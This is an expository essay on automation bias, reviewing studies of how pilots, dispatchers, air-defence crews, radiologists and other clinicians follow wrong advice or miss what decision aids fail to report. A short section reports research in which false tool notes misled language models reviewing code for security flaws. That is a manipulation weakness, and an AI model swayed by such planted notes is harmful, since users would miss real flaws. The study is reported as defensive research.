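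If the assumptions about typical costs and errors are correct, the adjusted estimate of the chosen route will be right on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also shows that choices based on adjusted estimates will be at least as good on average as those based on raw estimates. But people usually assume that true values vary more widely than they do, which makes the adjustment too small. The method also requires someone to know which estimates are unreliable, so it would not have helped with the San Antonio flight unless the designers had first set the program to treat a gap between two storms as harder to forecast than clear sky.

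A simpler remedy is to choose an option using one set of estimates and report the estimate for it from another. An airline could pick a route using one weather model, then calculate the fuel needed for that route using a second. If the two models' errors are independent, choosing a route because the first model underestimated its fuel does not make the second model more likely to underestimate it. The displayed estimate will then be right on average, although the choice may be worse because it uses only half the available information.

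### Why the flaw is hard to see

A search program has already applied its own criteria to any suggestion an operator checks. If it removed every route with forecast turbulence or precipitation, the route it suggests will look clear on a display of those forecasts. The route will also do well on time and fuel if the program used those to rank it. The operator can confirm all of this without learning anything about a factor the designers left out.

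In 1985, when many companies were building expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, the Westinghouse researcher David Woods criticised their typical design in *Cognitive Technologies*. The user supplies the data the program asks for, and the program returns a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject that solution. Woods thought that users in this position might reject everything, or might accept everything because the consequences for them of wrongly overriding the program would be too severe.

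Woods also asked how users could recognise a bad solution. The solution might look odd for that kind of problem, or they might remember that the program tends to fail in such situations. Neither clue helps much the first time an omitted factor matters. Users could also solve the problem themselves and compare the answers, but that takes time and a skill they may be losing. If they work from the same forecast as the program, they may also make the same mistake. Woods quoted a complaint from chip design, where a program would wire most of a circuit and leave the engineer to connect the last five wires. The engineer did not know why the program had placed the parts that way and had to rethink the whole problem.

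Telling such an operator to be more sceptical may not help. Suppose 10 of every 100 suggestions are bad and nothing on the display distinguishes them. An operator who rejects 30 suggestions will, on average, reject 3 bad ones and 27 good ones. Rejecting more suggestions will catch more bad ones but discard good ones at the same rate. To do better, the operator needs information about what the program left out.

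FAA traffic managers had such information under an earlier scheme, which began in 1992. Airlines had to request any route that differed from the one the FAA preferred, and traffic managers checked each request against the expected congestion. Smith and colleagues report that one airline made more than 15,000 requests in a year and that the FAA approved 75% of them, saving an estimated 13.4 million pounds of fuel. The airlines' calculations covered what a route would cost them but not where the bottlenecks were, which the traffic managers knew. The checks also took extra staff, which is partly why the FAA later relaxed them.

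Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, observed technicians using an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The designers had given the technicians the job of collecting data for the program. In practice the technicians ran into faults the program could not handle, instructions that left out necessary details, and mistakes they had to recover from. They could correct the diagnosis only by taking an active part and drawing on their own knowledge of the equipment, and the design made little provision for this. Unlike a route planner, such a program determines which measurements the technician takes, so an error in its diagnosis can also keep the technician from seeing the evidence against it.

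### Replanning and landing under pressure

Operators often use search tools because they have no time to search themselves. In two experiments on replanning, people had between 20 and 125 seconds to adjust a route on a computer map after conditions suddenly changed. They worked without help, with a program that reduced exposure to hazards, with one that met fuel and arrival-time limits, or with one that did both. The programs helped less as people had more time.

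People made more routing errors when the program handled only part of the problem than when it handled all or none of it. This is plausibly because they had to fit the goal it had left out into a finished route, and a change that saves fuel can take the route back into a hazard. People with the full program were reluctant to change its route even when they could have improved it significantly.

Emergency landings raise the same difficulty with more at stake. Ockerman and a colleague's *Supporting mixed-initiative emergency flight planning by portraying procedure context information* describes planning one as too hard for a person to do well in the time available, but "too open-ended for automation to perform perfectly in every situation". Tests of NASA's landing planner support both claims. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014)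 summarises an earlier simulator study in which pilots generally decided faster and better with the planner when the weather was very poor. Many pilots, however, preferred a long runway to a shorter one with better weather and wind. Those who rejected the planner's advice and chose a worse option for its longer runway tended to crash fatally. They had judged the options by a single feature, while the planner weighed several.

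Ho and colleagues then put twelve commercial pilots through six diversions, three of which involved something the planner had no data on, such as a sick passenger or a shattered windshield. In those three, the planner's top choice was not the best one. The pilots could see ratings of each airport's medical and maintenance facilities, so they had enough information to notice the problem. One version of the display gave only the basic facts about each option. Another added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, and a third also explained the planner's reasons.

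The amount of explanation affected how much the pilots trusted the planner. This effect is not necessarily an improvement in the three cases where the planner lacked a crucial fact, because an explanation of a score can cover only what went into the score. For example, a pilot can't learn from a 95% chance of landing at the first attempt whether there is a hospital nearby. The pilots also worked through slides with no time limit, so the experiment shows little about what they would do in a real emergency.

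Watts and colleagues tested a different landing aid with eight airline pilots, each of whom faced eight simulated emergencies. The pilots took an average of 110 seconds to choose from a ranked list of landing sites. They chose the top-ranked site in 37 of the 64 runs, or 57.8%, and one of the top three in all but four. They looked at details of about six sites when the emergency was unfamiliar and fewer than four when it was familiar.

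These pilots did not accept the first suggestion automatically, but it is hard to say whether they were right to reject it. The researchers had one experienced pilot rank the sites in advance, and used that ranking both as the aid's advice and as the standard for judging the choices. When the emergency was a fire on board, seven of the eight pilots rejected the top-ranked site. They may have chosen badly under pressure, or the experienced pilot, who had unlimited time, may have given too little weight to landing quickly. One participant said that in a fire a pilot needs to know only the nearest runway. None of the scenarios included deliberately bad advice, so the experiment did not test whether pilots would catch it.

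### The Alaska Airlines trial

Airline dispatchers usually plan a route before departure, when they have more time than a pilot does in an emergency. In mid-2020 Alaska Airlines began a six-month trial of Flyways, Airspace Intelligence's program for finding improvements to planned routes. Dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, Karen Kwon reported in *Aerospace America*. The airline then licensed the program and calculated that it saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022.

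The 32% acceptance rate shows that professionals in daily work do not accept whatever a search tool proposes, but not whether they reject the right suggestions. If nine in ten suggestions were good, the dispatchers must have turned down at least 58 good ones out of every 100 suggestions. If only a third were good, they may have filtered them almost perfectly, or they may have accepted many of the wrong ones. The average saving does not show which happened either, because it could hide a few bad routes among many slightly faster ones. The optimizer's curse could also inflate the savings that dispatchers see beside each suggestion, so it would be useful to know whether the accepted routes saved as much as the program had predicted.

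When a dispatcher dismisses a suggestion, Flyways prompts them for the reason, such as the weather or a route too close to an area the aircraft should avoid. If many dispatchers give the same reason, the designers may have found a factor missing from the model. Kwon reports that the designers have to filter some of this feedback, because a program that learned to copy every human choice would stop finding routes that people overlook.

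The use of such tools has outpaced the published evidence on them. Akhtar's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers* reviews the research from the perspective of a working dispatcher in Qatar. Developers have mostly tested their delay and fuel predictions on historical data, and Akhtar found little published evidence on how dispatchers use those predictions when they release a flight. Smith, McCoy and Layton concluded in 1997 that recommendations shape a dispatcher's first assessment of the situation, but Akhtar lists this as an open question.

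## How people come to follow wrong advice

Operators who follow a wrong suggestion usually have access to information that contradicts it. For example, a pilot who receives a false message that an engine is on fire can also check that engine's gauges. The pilot makes a commission error by shutting the engine down, either without looking at the gauges or after looking at them and believing the message anyway. Most research on commission errors concerns this failure to use contradictory information.

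It can be sensible for operators not to check an aid's advice. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and catches mistakes that would each take five minutes to repair. If the aid is wrong 6% of the time, a check saves an average of 18 seconds of repair work, so it is worthwhile. If the aid is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves only six seconds, which is less time than it takes. But operators seldom know these numbers, and an average can mislead them because mistakes may cluster. A brittle aid may be right for months and then wrong several times in one afternoon, in weather its designers did not account for.

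### Not looking, or not believing

People may follow wrong advice because they don't look at other information, which Skitka called "short-circuited analysis," or because they look at it and discount it. If they don't look, commission errors have much the same cause as omission errors, and a designer might reduce both by making the other information harder to miss. Better displays may not help if people discount what they see, and Skitka thought discounting would be very difficult to correct.

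The experiment with gauges and waypoints could not show whether a student who pressed the wrong button had ignored the gauge or had read it but doubted it despite knowing that the gauges never failed. Skitka therefore wrote three scenarios that described both the computer's report and the gauge readings, so that nobody could overlook either.

In the first scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a loud bang while flying a twin-engine airliner. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, one for each combination of the computer's accuracy (90%, 80% or 50%), the gauges' accuracy (90%, 80% or 50%) and the distance to the nearest airport (close or far). Students with no preference for either source would therefore side with the computer in half of their choices.

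Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. On average, they sided with the computer over the gauges 50.5% of the time. Given sampling error, the true figure could be between about 46% and 55%, so they may have had a small overall preference for the computer, but not a large one. The average combines many students who sided with the computer about two-thirds of the time with many others who sided with the gauges about as often.

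The other scenarios concerned an overheating car (69 students) and an overheating nuclear reactor (61 students). Half of the students read that the computer had found a problem and the gauges had not, and the other half read the reverse. Again, the students showed no overall preference for the computer, but they did prefer to act. In the reactor scenario, they sided with the computer in about 68% of choices when it called for a shutdown and in about 31% when it reported that all was well. They favoured a shutdown most strongly when a missed fault could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, they leaned toward pulling over only if they were in a safe neighbourhood.

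Automated aids mostly prompt people to act, so people who seem to be deferring to a machine may sometimes just prefer acting to doing nothing. This could partly explain the earlier result that students followed about four of six wrong instructions to press a button.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they do not check other sources of information. The scenarios support this only by elimination. The bias toward the computer disappeared when students had no need to look for information, but the students also knew exactly how reliable each source was. Pilots do not have those percentages during an emergency. The scenarios therefore do not rule out that a pilot who has seen a warning system work for years and a gauge stick twice might look at the gauge and discount it.

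### Engine fires in the simulator

The airplane scenario came from an experiment in which Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992, *Electronic Checklists*) gave professional crews in a flight simulator conflicting signs of engine trouble. Some crews had a paper checklist. Others had an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft and recommended shutting down engine 1, although the engine instruments showed that engine 2 had the worse damage. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with paper.

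Crews with the electronic checklist also discussed less information before they decided. That fits the first explanation better than the second, because a crew discounting the instruments would probably have mentioned them. Simulator studies with professional crews are usually small, and with four crews in each group, the difference of 75% to 25% would be three crews against one. By Fisher's exact test, a 75% to 25% split would be statistically significant only with at least twelve crews in each group.

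Even without a computer recommendation, 25% of the paper-checklist group shut down the wrong engine, so the conflicting signs were hard to interpret. The electronic checklist seems to have made a difficult diagnosis worse.

In a later study, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. During one simulated flight, a false engine fire message appeared without any of the other signs of a fire. Every pilot who received the message shut down the engine. Afterwards, 67% of them remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that had not been there.

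A pilot with such a memory might have glanced at the instruments and seen what the message led them to expect, or might not have looked at all and filled in the missing detail when an experimenter asked about the decision. Either way, asking operators whether they checked is a poor method of finding out, even when, like these pilots, they are asked soon after the event and have no apparent reason to lie. Airlines and accident investigators rely heavily on such accounts.

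It is harder to say that the pilots decided badly. Ignoring a real engine fire can destroy an aircraft, whereas an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, so a pilot might reasonably act on the message alone if false warnings are rare. The error was serious mainly because the pilots could have used the missing signs to find out more, and they do not seem to have done so.

### What wrong advice costs

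An aid that produces commission errors can still be worth having if it is right often enough. The stall rates from the icing experiment (30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information) allow a rough calculation. Let *p* be the proportion of encounters in which the aid is right. The aid breaks even when

18*p* + 89(1 − *p*) = 30

which gives *p* = 59/71, or about 83%. The aid in the experiment was right 70% of the time. At that rate pilots would stall in about 39% of encounters, so they would do better without it.

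The threshold is high because a wrong report adds 59 percentage points to the stall rate and a right one removes only 12, so it takes about five right reports to make up for one wrong one. Even if every wrong report led to a stall, rather than 89% of them, the threshold would rise only to 85%. The threshold depends more on how much the aid helps when it is right. If accurate information had cut stalls to 5%, the aid would have broken even at 70% accuracy.

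The result is similar for Skitka's students. They gave about 13 more correct responses per 100 events when their aid worked and about 52 fewer per 100 when it failed, so the gains and losses would have balanced if the aid had been right about 80% of the time. It was right 88% of the time, so the students still did better with it. Both calculations assume that people would treat a more reliable aid the same way, but they would probably check it less.

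Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who ran the icing experiment, recommended status displays over command displays for dangerous work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. In their experiment, wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information, but McGuirl and Sarter (2006) did not find this difference in a follow-up with the same simulated task. The original experiment had only nine pilots in each group, so a few unusual pilots could have produced the difference.

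Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had people match the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield with a friendly unit to attack it. People chose correctly 89% of the time without an aid, but only 70% of the time when an aid gave them wrong advice. Even if correct advice had led to perfect choices, the aid would have had to be right at least 63% of the time to improve accuracy. When the aid was fairly reliable, its mistakes did more harm if it recommended a choice than if it only organised the information. When it was less reliable, mistakes in both forms did harm. Recommendations may therefore be more dangerous than organised information mainly when people have some trust in the aid, which could help explain why the icing results differed.

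### A beacon near Bogotá

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965 was descending toward Cali, Colombia, when the controller offered the crew a more direct approach to the opposite end of the runway. They accepted, which left them little time to descend and reprogram the flight computer. According to the Colombian civil aviation authority's accident report, the new approach used a radio beacon called Rozo, marked R on the pilots' chart.

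One of the pilots entered R, and the computer listed beacons with that identifier. Rozo was not on the list because the database stored it under its full name. The first entry was Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. The pilot selected it, and the autopilot began a left turn to the east. The crew took about a minute to notice the turn. They then steered back to the right while still descending, and the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

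The computer could not judge whether Romeo was a sensible destination. It returned the nearest match in its data, much as the flight-planning program returned the shortest route within its limits. Pilots who knew that the list put nearby beacons first had good reason to expect the right one at the top. Rozo's absence was hard to notice because the list gave no sign that a beacon was missing.

The pilots could have caught the mistake. The map display showed the new course, the compass showed the turn, and the airline required both pilots to verify such a change before carrying it out. This looks more like a failure to check than a decision to trust the computer over other evidence. The investigators also blamed the crew for planning the approach poorly, not abandoning it, and not returning to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. Choosing the wrong beacon would have mattered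 much less if the pilots had stopped descending until they knew where they were.

### Two aircraft that looked like missiles

Operators of the Patriot air-defence system had fewer ways to check its conclusions. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry reported that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

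The board found that the criteria for classifying such missiles were too broad. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, and the Tornado did not identify itself as friendly, probably because of a fault in its own equipment. The board noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

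Ten days later Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system again mistook an aircraft for a missile. In a 2005 report on the system's performance, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot operations as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

According to the same report, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq made about nine ballistic missile attacks on areas with Patriot batteries. If the system mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile reports would be wrong. An operator who knew only that the system classified aircraft correctly 99.99% of the time would trust its missile reports far too much.

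Neither of Skitka's explanations fits the Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado very well, because both assume the operator has good contrary evidence to look at or discount. The crew's best remaining check was to wait, which would have been disastrous if the missile had been real.

### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

In studies of medical AI, clinicians usually have the evidence in front of them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included practice in critically evaluating the models' output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations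 unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group whose advice included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with errors.

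These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group's first choice was right only about 62% of the time on the other three. Also, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, accuracy cues beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

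The first trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

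*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment on mammograms that found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the supposed product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

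| Experience of radiologist | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than the others, but they still misrated more than half of the images that came with one. They had little warning, because the wrong suggestions began after ten correct ones in a row. The suggestions in the study were wrong in 30% of cases, and a real product might not be wrong that often.

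The distinction between failing to look at evidence and discounting it is less clear with the mammograms. The radiologists had to look at each image to rate it, so they did not skip the evidence as a pilot might skip a gauge. But a mammogram does not show a problem as plainly as a gauge does. A radiologist who has just read that an image is probably benign may search it less thoroughly, which would be a failure to look, or may find an ambiguous shadow and decide that it is harmless, which would be discounting. The final rating would be the same in either case.

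### Meeting the machine halfway

When advice is a number, a person can follow it partway instead of fully accepting or rejecting it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

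The experts' final estimates were close to the average of their own first estimates and the AI's, which had weights of 0.55 and 0.44 in the researchers' statistical model. An expert who first estimated 20% tumour cells and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would finish at about 29%, which is above the 25% minimum for direct DNA sequencing. With the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

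Rosbach and colleagues treat this pull toward the AI's figure as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. But averaging two independent estimates often reduces error, and the experts' average error fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Giving the AI's estimate nearly half the weight is a mistake when that estimate is clearly worse than the expert's. The experts gave inaccurate AI estimates less weight than accurate ones, but they still didn't ignore them.

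The researchers counted an estimate as an outright error if it fell on the wrong side of the 25% threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert who had been correct alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong moved to the correct side. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates became more accurate on average.

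The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the chance of being misled when the AI was wrong and the expert was right must have been higher. However, some of the 38 changes might have happened without any advice, because experts judging the same image twice by eye sometimes give different answers. The study had no group that repeated the task unaided, so it is unknown how many would have.

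Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it, but their average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points with the countdown. Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less. Experts who felt sure of their unaided estimates tended to move less toward the AI, while those who felt sure of their final estimates tended to have moved more. Confidence after receiving advice is therefore a poor sign that an expert has checked the advice.

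These experts formed an opinion before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before making their own judgement. The effect was especially strong when a language model's explanation came first. The flight-planning experiments had given only weak evidence that early suggestions are more harmful, so this result adds support.

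Seeing a model's reasoning may not undo the effect of its misleading advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested physicians before and after they saw a model's response. When the response was misleading, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, from about 6 to more than 5,800, is so wide that the estimate of the effect's size is almost useless.

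### Cadets and the public

Training might help people resist wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had attended university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. A human analyst or an AI then usually offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer.

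On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

The cadets in the study followed less bad advice than the public, but their greater training in AI and military decisions is only one plausible reason. They were also better at the task. In five practice trials they identified 77% of aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but five trials give only a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become far more familiar.

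Kahn and colleagues also report that each group rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. That figure appears to count participants as rejecting advice when they had identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer. The count for the public covers 1,592 trials, almost exactly the number of easier aircraft for which they would have received AI advice of any kind. If these cases were included, the true rate of rejection could be much lower.

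### When the user is a language model

Language models can also follow wrong advice from other software. Programmers use these models to look for security flaws in code, often giving them notes from an analysis tool. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested eleven model configurations with true and false notes about the same code. False assurances that a safety check was present reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to search the code for the check and find it.

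The result is weak evidence about why people make commission errors, because language models don't face the pressure of landing a flight or the fear of a fire. It does show that a false alarm can prompt a search that exposes the mistake, while a false reassurance gives no reason to search. Instructions to treat the notes sceptically did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

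## How people miss what the aid does not report

An operator makes an omission error by missing a problem that the aid did not report. Wrong advice at least gives the operator something on the screen to check, but when the aid reports nothing, the operator will find the problem only by looking for it without a prompt.

When an aid is usually right, people have little reason to keep checking what it monitors. A glance at a gauge nearly always shows that nothing has changed, whereas neglected steering or radio calls go visibly wrong. Operators therefore give more attention to those other tasks and take the absence of an alert to mean that all is well.

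Operators who take an aid's silence to mean that nothing is wrong are usually right. Suppose a fault occurs in one minute out of 100, and the aid reports 94% of faults and never raises a false alarm. In a minute without an alert, the chance of a fault is 0.0006 ÷ 0.9906, or about 1 in 1,650, compared with 1 in 100 for an operator with no aid. Silence from a working aid is therefore strong evidence that nothing is wrong. But if a loose cable has cut the aid off from its sensors, its silence is no evidence either way and the chance is 1 in 100 again, although the screen may look the same.

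### When monitoring competes with other work

An early experiment found almost no such effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 university students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had an aid that announced these pairs but missed two of the 24. Each group of 20 students therefore had 40 chances to catch a pair the aid missed. Students with the aid caught 35, and students without it caught 36.

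The aid slowed the students down at first. Students with the aid took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the first unreported conflict, compared with 14.1 seconds for students without it. For the second, near the end of the session, the averages were 26.0 seconds with the aid and 23.9 without. A few very slow students raised the aided group's first average, and after the first unreported conflict everyone in that group had some evidence that the aid could miss things. Students with the aid were as quick as the others to notice a different signal, three Xs in place of an aircraft's altitude, so they don't seem to have scanned the screen less.

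These students only had to watch the screen, whereas participants in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had other tasks too. In a flight simulation, they steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to step in when the software missed one. The software caught about seven in every eight malfunctions throughout for one group and slightly more than half throughout for another. For the other participants, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

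People whose software had constant reliability noticed 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose software varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people noticed nearly every malfunction the software missed, whether or not its reliability varied. This agrees with the radar screen result and suggests that people miss failures because other work competes for their attention.

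The experiment compared software of constant reliability with software whose reliability changed, and some of the constant software was poor, so the result does not show that people stop checking because the software is good. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes another experiment that varied how good the software was. People caught more failures when the software was less reliable, but still fewer than when they monitored by hand, so even a fairly poor aid can make people worse at monitoring.

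Participants in these sessions encountered failures far more often than most pilots do. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had the software fail only once. About half of the participants who had other tasks noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it when it occurred in the last ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the first ten. When monitoring was the only task, most participants noticed it. These proportions are imprecise because each person saw only one failure, but the situation is closer to real work, where an operator may go years without seeing an aid fail.

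### Looking and noticing

If operators shift their attention from an automated task to other tasks, their eye movements should reflect this. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of free flight, a scheme in which pilots and controllers share decisions about routes. An aid that detected conflicts between aircraft improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload as long as it worked. When the aid was imperfect, the controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less.

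Merritt and colleagues cite two other eye-tracking studies with similar results. Eye-tracking studies are better evidence than a count of missed failures because they measure where people looked separately from what they missed. The link between the two is still a correlation. A tired or overloaded controller might look at the radar less and also miss more of what was on it.

The controllers' experience did not prevent the effect. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Whether practice with failures works better is a question for the research on fault diagnosis.

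Putting the gauges where operators were already looking did not solve the problem, which suggests that where they look is not all that matters. In the 1993 simulation, the gauges were to one side of the steering task. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved them to the centre of the screen, and Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed them on the steering display, but people still missed the software's failures.

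People can look straight at something and not notice it. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had added. Many had looked directly at it. A person steering by a display with gauges laid over it may miss a gauge in much the same way. This makes the attention account harder to test, because showing that an operator looked at a gauge doesn't prove that the operator attended to it.

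### What the students' aid was good for

In the experiment with gauges and waypoints that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3%. The students with the aid still finished with a higher total score.

Skitka's scoring helps explain how both could be true. Pressing any button counted as noticing one of the six unannounced events, but only the correct button counted for the 88 events on which the aid was right. Students without the aid pressed the correct button for 82% of those 88 events. They probably noticed most of the other 18% too, but pressed the wrong button or responded too late. Much of the aid's benefit may therefore have come from telling students what to press, while much of its harm came from students no longer watching for themselves.

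The tracking results do not fit the attention account well. Students with the aid did not track significantly better than the others, although they should have kept the marker closer to its target if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. They also rated the work as equally difficult. Tracking scores varied widely between students, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Or the students with the aid may have watched the gauges less and done nothing useful with the attention they saved.

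Students who missed more events tended to agree more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints, and that it had made their responses more accurate. Each belief had a correlation of 0.44 with the number of missed events, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation between students. Skitka asked about these beliefs only at the end, so the students may have been describing how they had used the aid rather than an attitude that caused the errors.

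### Unmarked cancers and missing alerts

Software for reading mammograms marks areas that might be cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) asked 20 film readers in Britain to judge 60 sets of mammograms with these marks, and another 19 to judge the same images without them. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had handled wrongly. Readers without the marks detected 46% of the cancers that the software had left unmarked, compared with 21% for readers who had the marks.

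These cancers were hard to spot, since readers without the software missed more than half of them. The researchers ran the second group as a follow-up rather than assigning readers to groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The missing mark may have caused only part of the drop, because a mark elsewhere on an image can draw a reader's eye away from an unmarked cancer.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested alerts that warn prescribers about dangerous drugs. They gave 120 Australian medical students, all in the last two years of their degrees, nine imaginary patients and a list of drugs to prescribe for each. One drug on every list was unsafe for that patient. The students saw correct alerts for three patients, faulty alerts for three and no alerts for the other three. The researchers told them that the alerts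 had occasionally been wrong and to always double-check them in the system's built-in drug reference.

| Alerts | Cases in which the student missed the unsafe drug |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Correct | 8.3% |
| Faulty (no alert for the unsafe drug) | 77.8% |

The researchers describe the difference between the first and last rows as 28.7% more missed errors. That is a difference in percentage points, and compared with the rate for students without alerts, misses rose by 58%. The correct alerts did even more good than the faulty ones did harm. If *p* is the proportion of unsafe drugs for which the alert appears, students miss equally many with and without the software when

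8.3*p* + 77.8(1 − *p*) = 49.1

which gives *p* = 28.7/69.5, or about 41%. The icing aid had to be right about 83% of the time to break even. The prescribing alerts need only half that because students missed so many unsafe drugs on their own. An experienced doctor who missed fewer would need better alerts. The calculation also ignores false alerts, which led students to leave out a safe drug that the patient needed in 64.3% of the cases where one appeared.

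Those false alerts also make it harder to say why students missed the unsafe drugs. Whenever the software failed to flag the unsafe drug, it flagged a safe one on the same list. A student who had just dealt with that alert could reasonably have thought the software had checked the whole list and found the problem. In some cases, opening the drug information triggered an interruption. Only 4 of the 120 students never triggered it when the alerts were faulty, compared with 36 when there were no alerts. So students with faulty alerts probably did look up drug information, but they may have looked up the drug that the alert named.

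Neither interruptions nor longer lists significantly changed the error rates. The students were doing only one task, so their errors fit poorly with the idea that people miss failures because several tasks compete for their attention. One possible explanation is that checking a drug against a reference takes far more effort than glancing at a gauge, so people may skip it even when they have nothing else to do. But if so, students should have missed more on lists of eight drugs than on lists of three, and they missed the unsafe drug in 75% of the longer cases with faulty alerts and 79% of the shorter ones.

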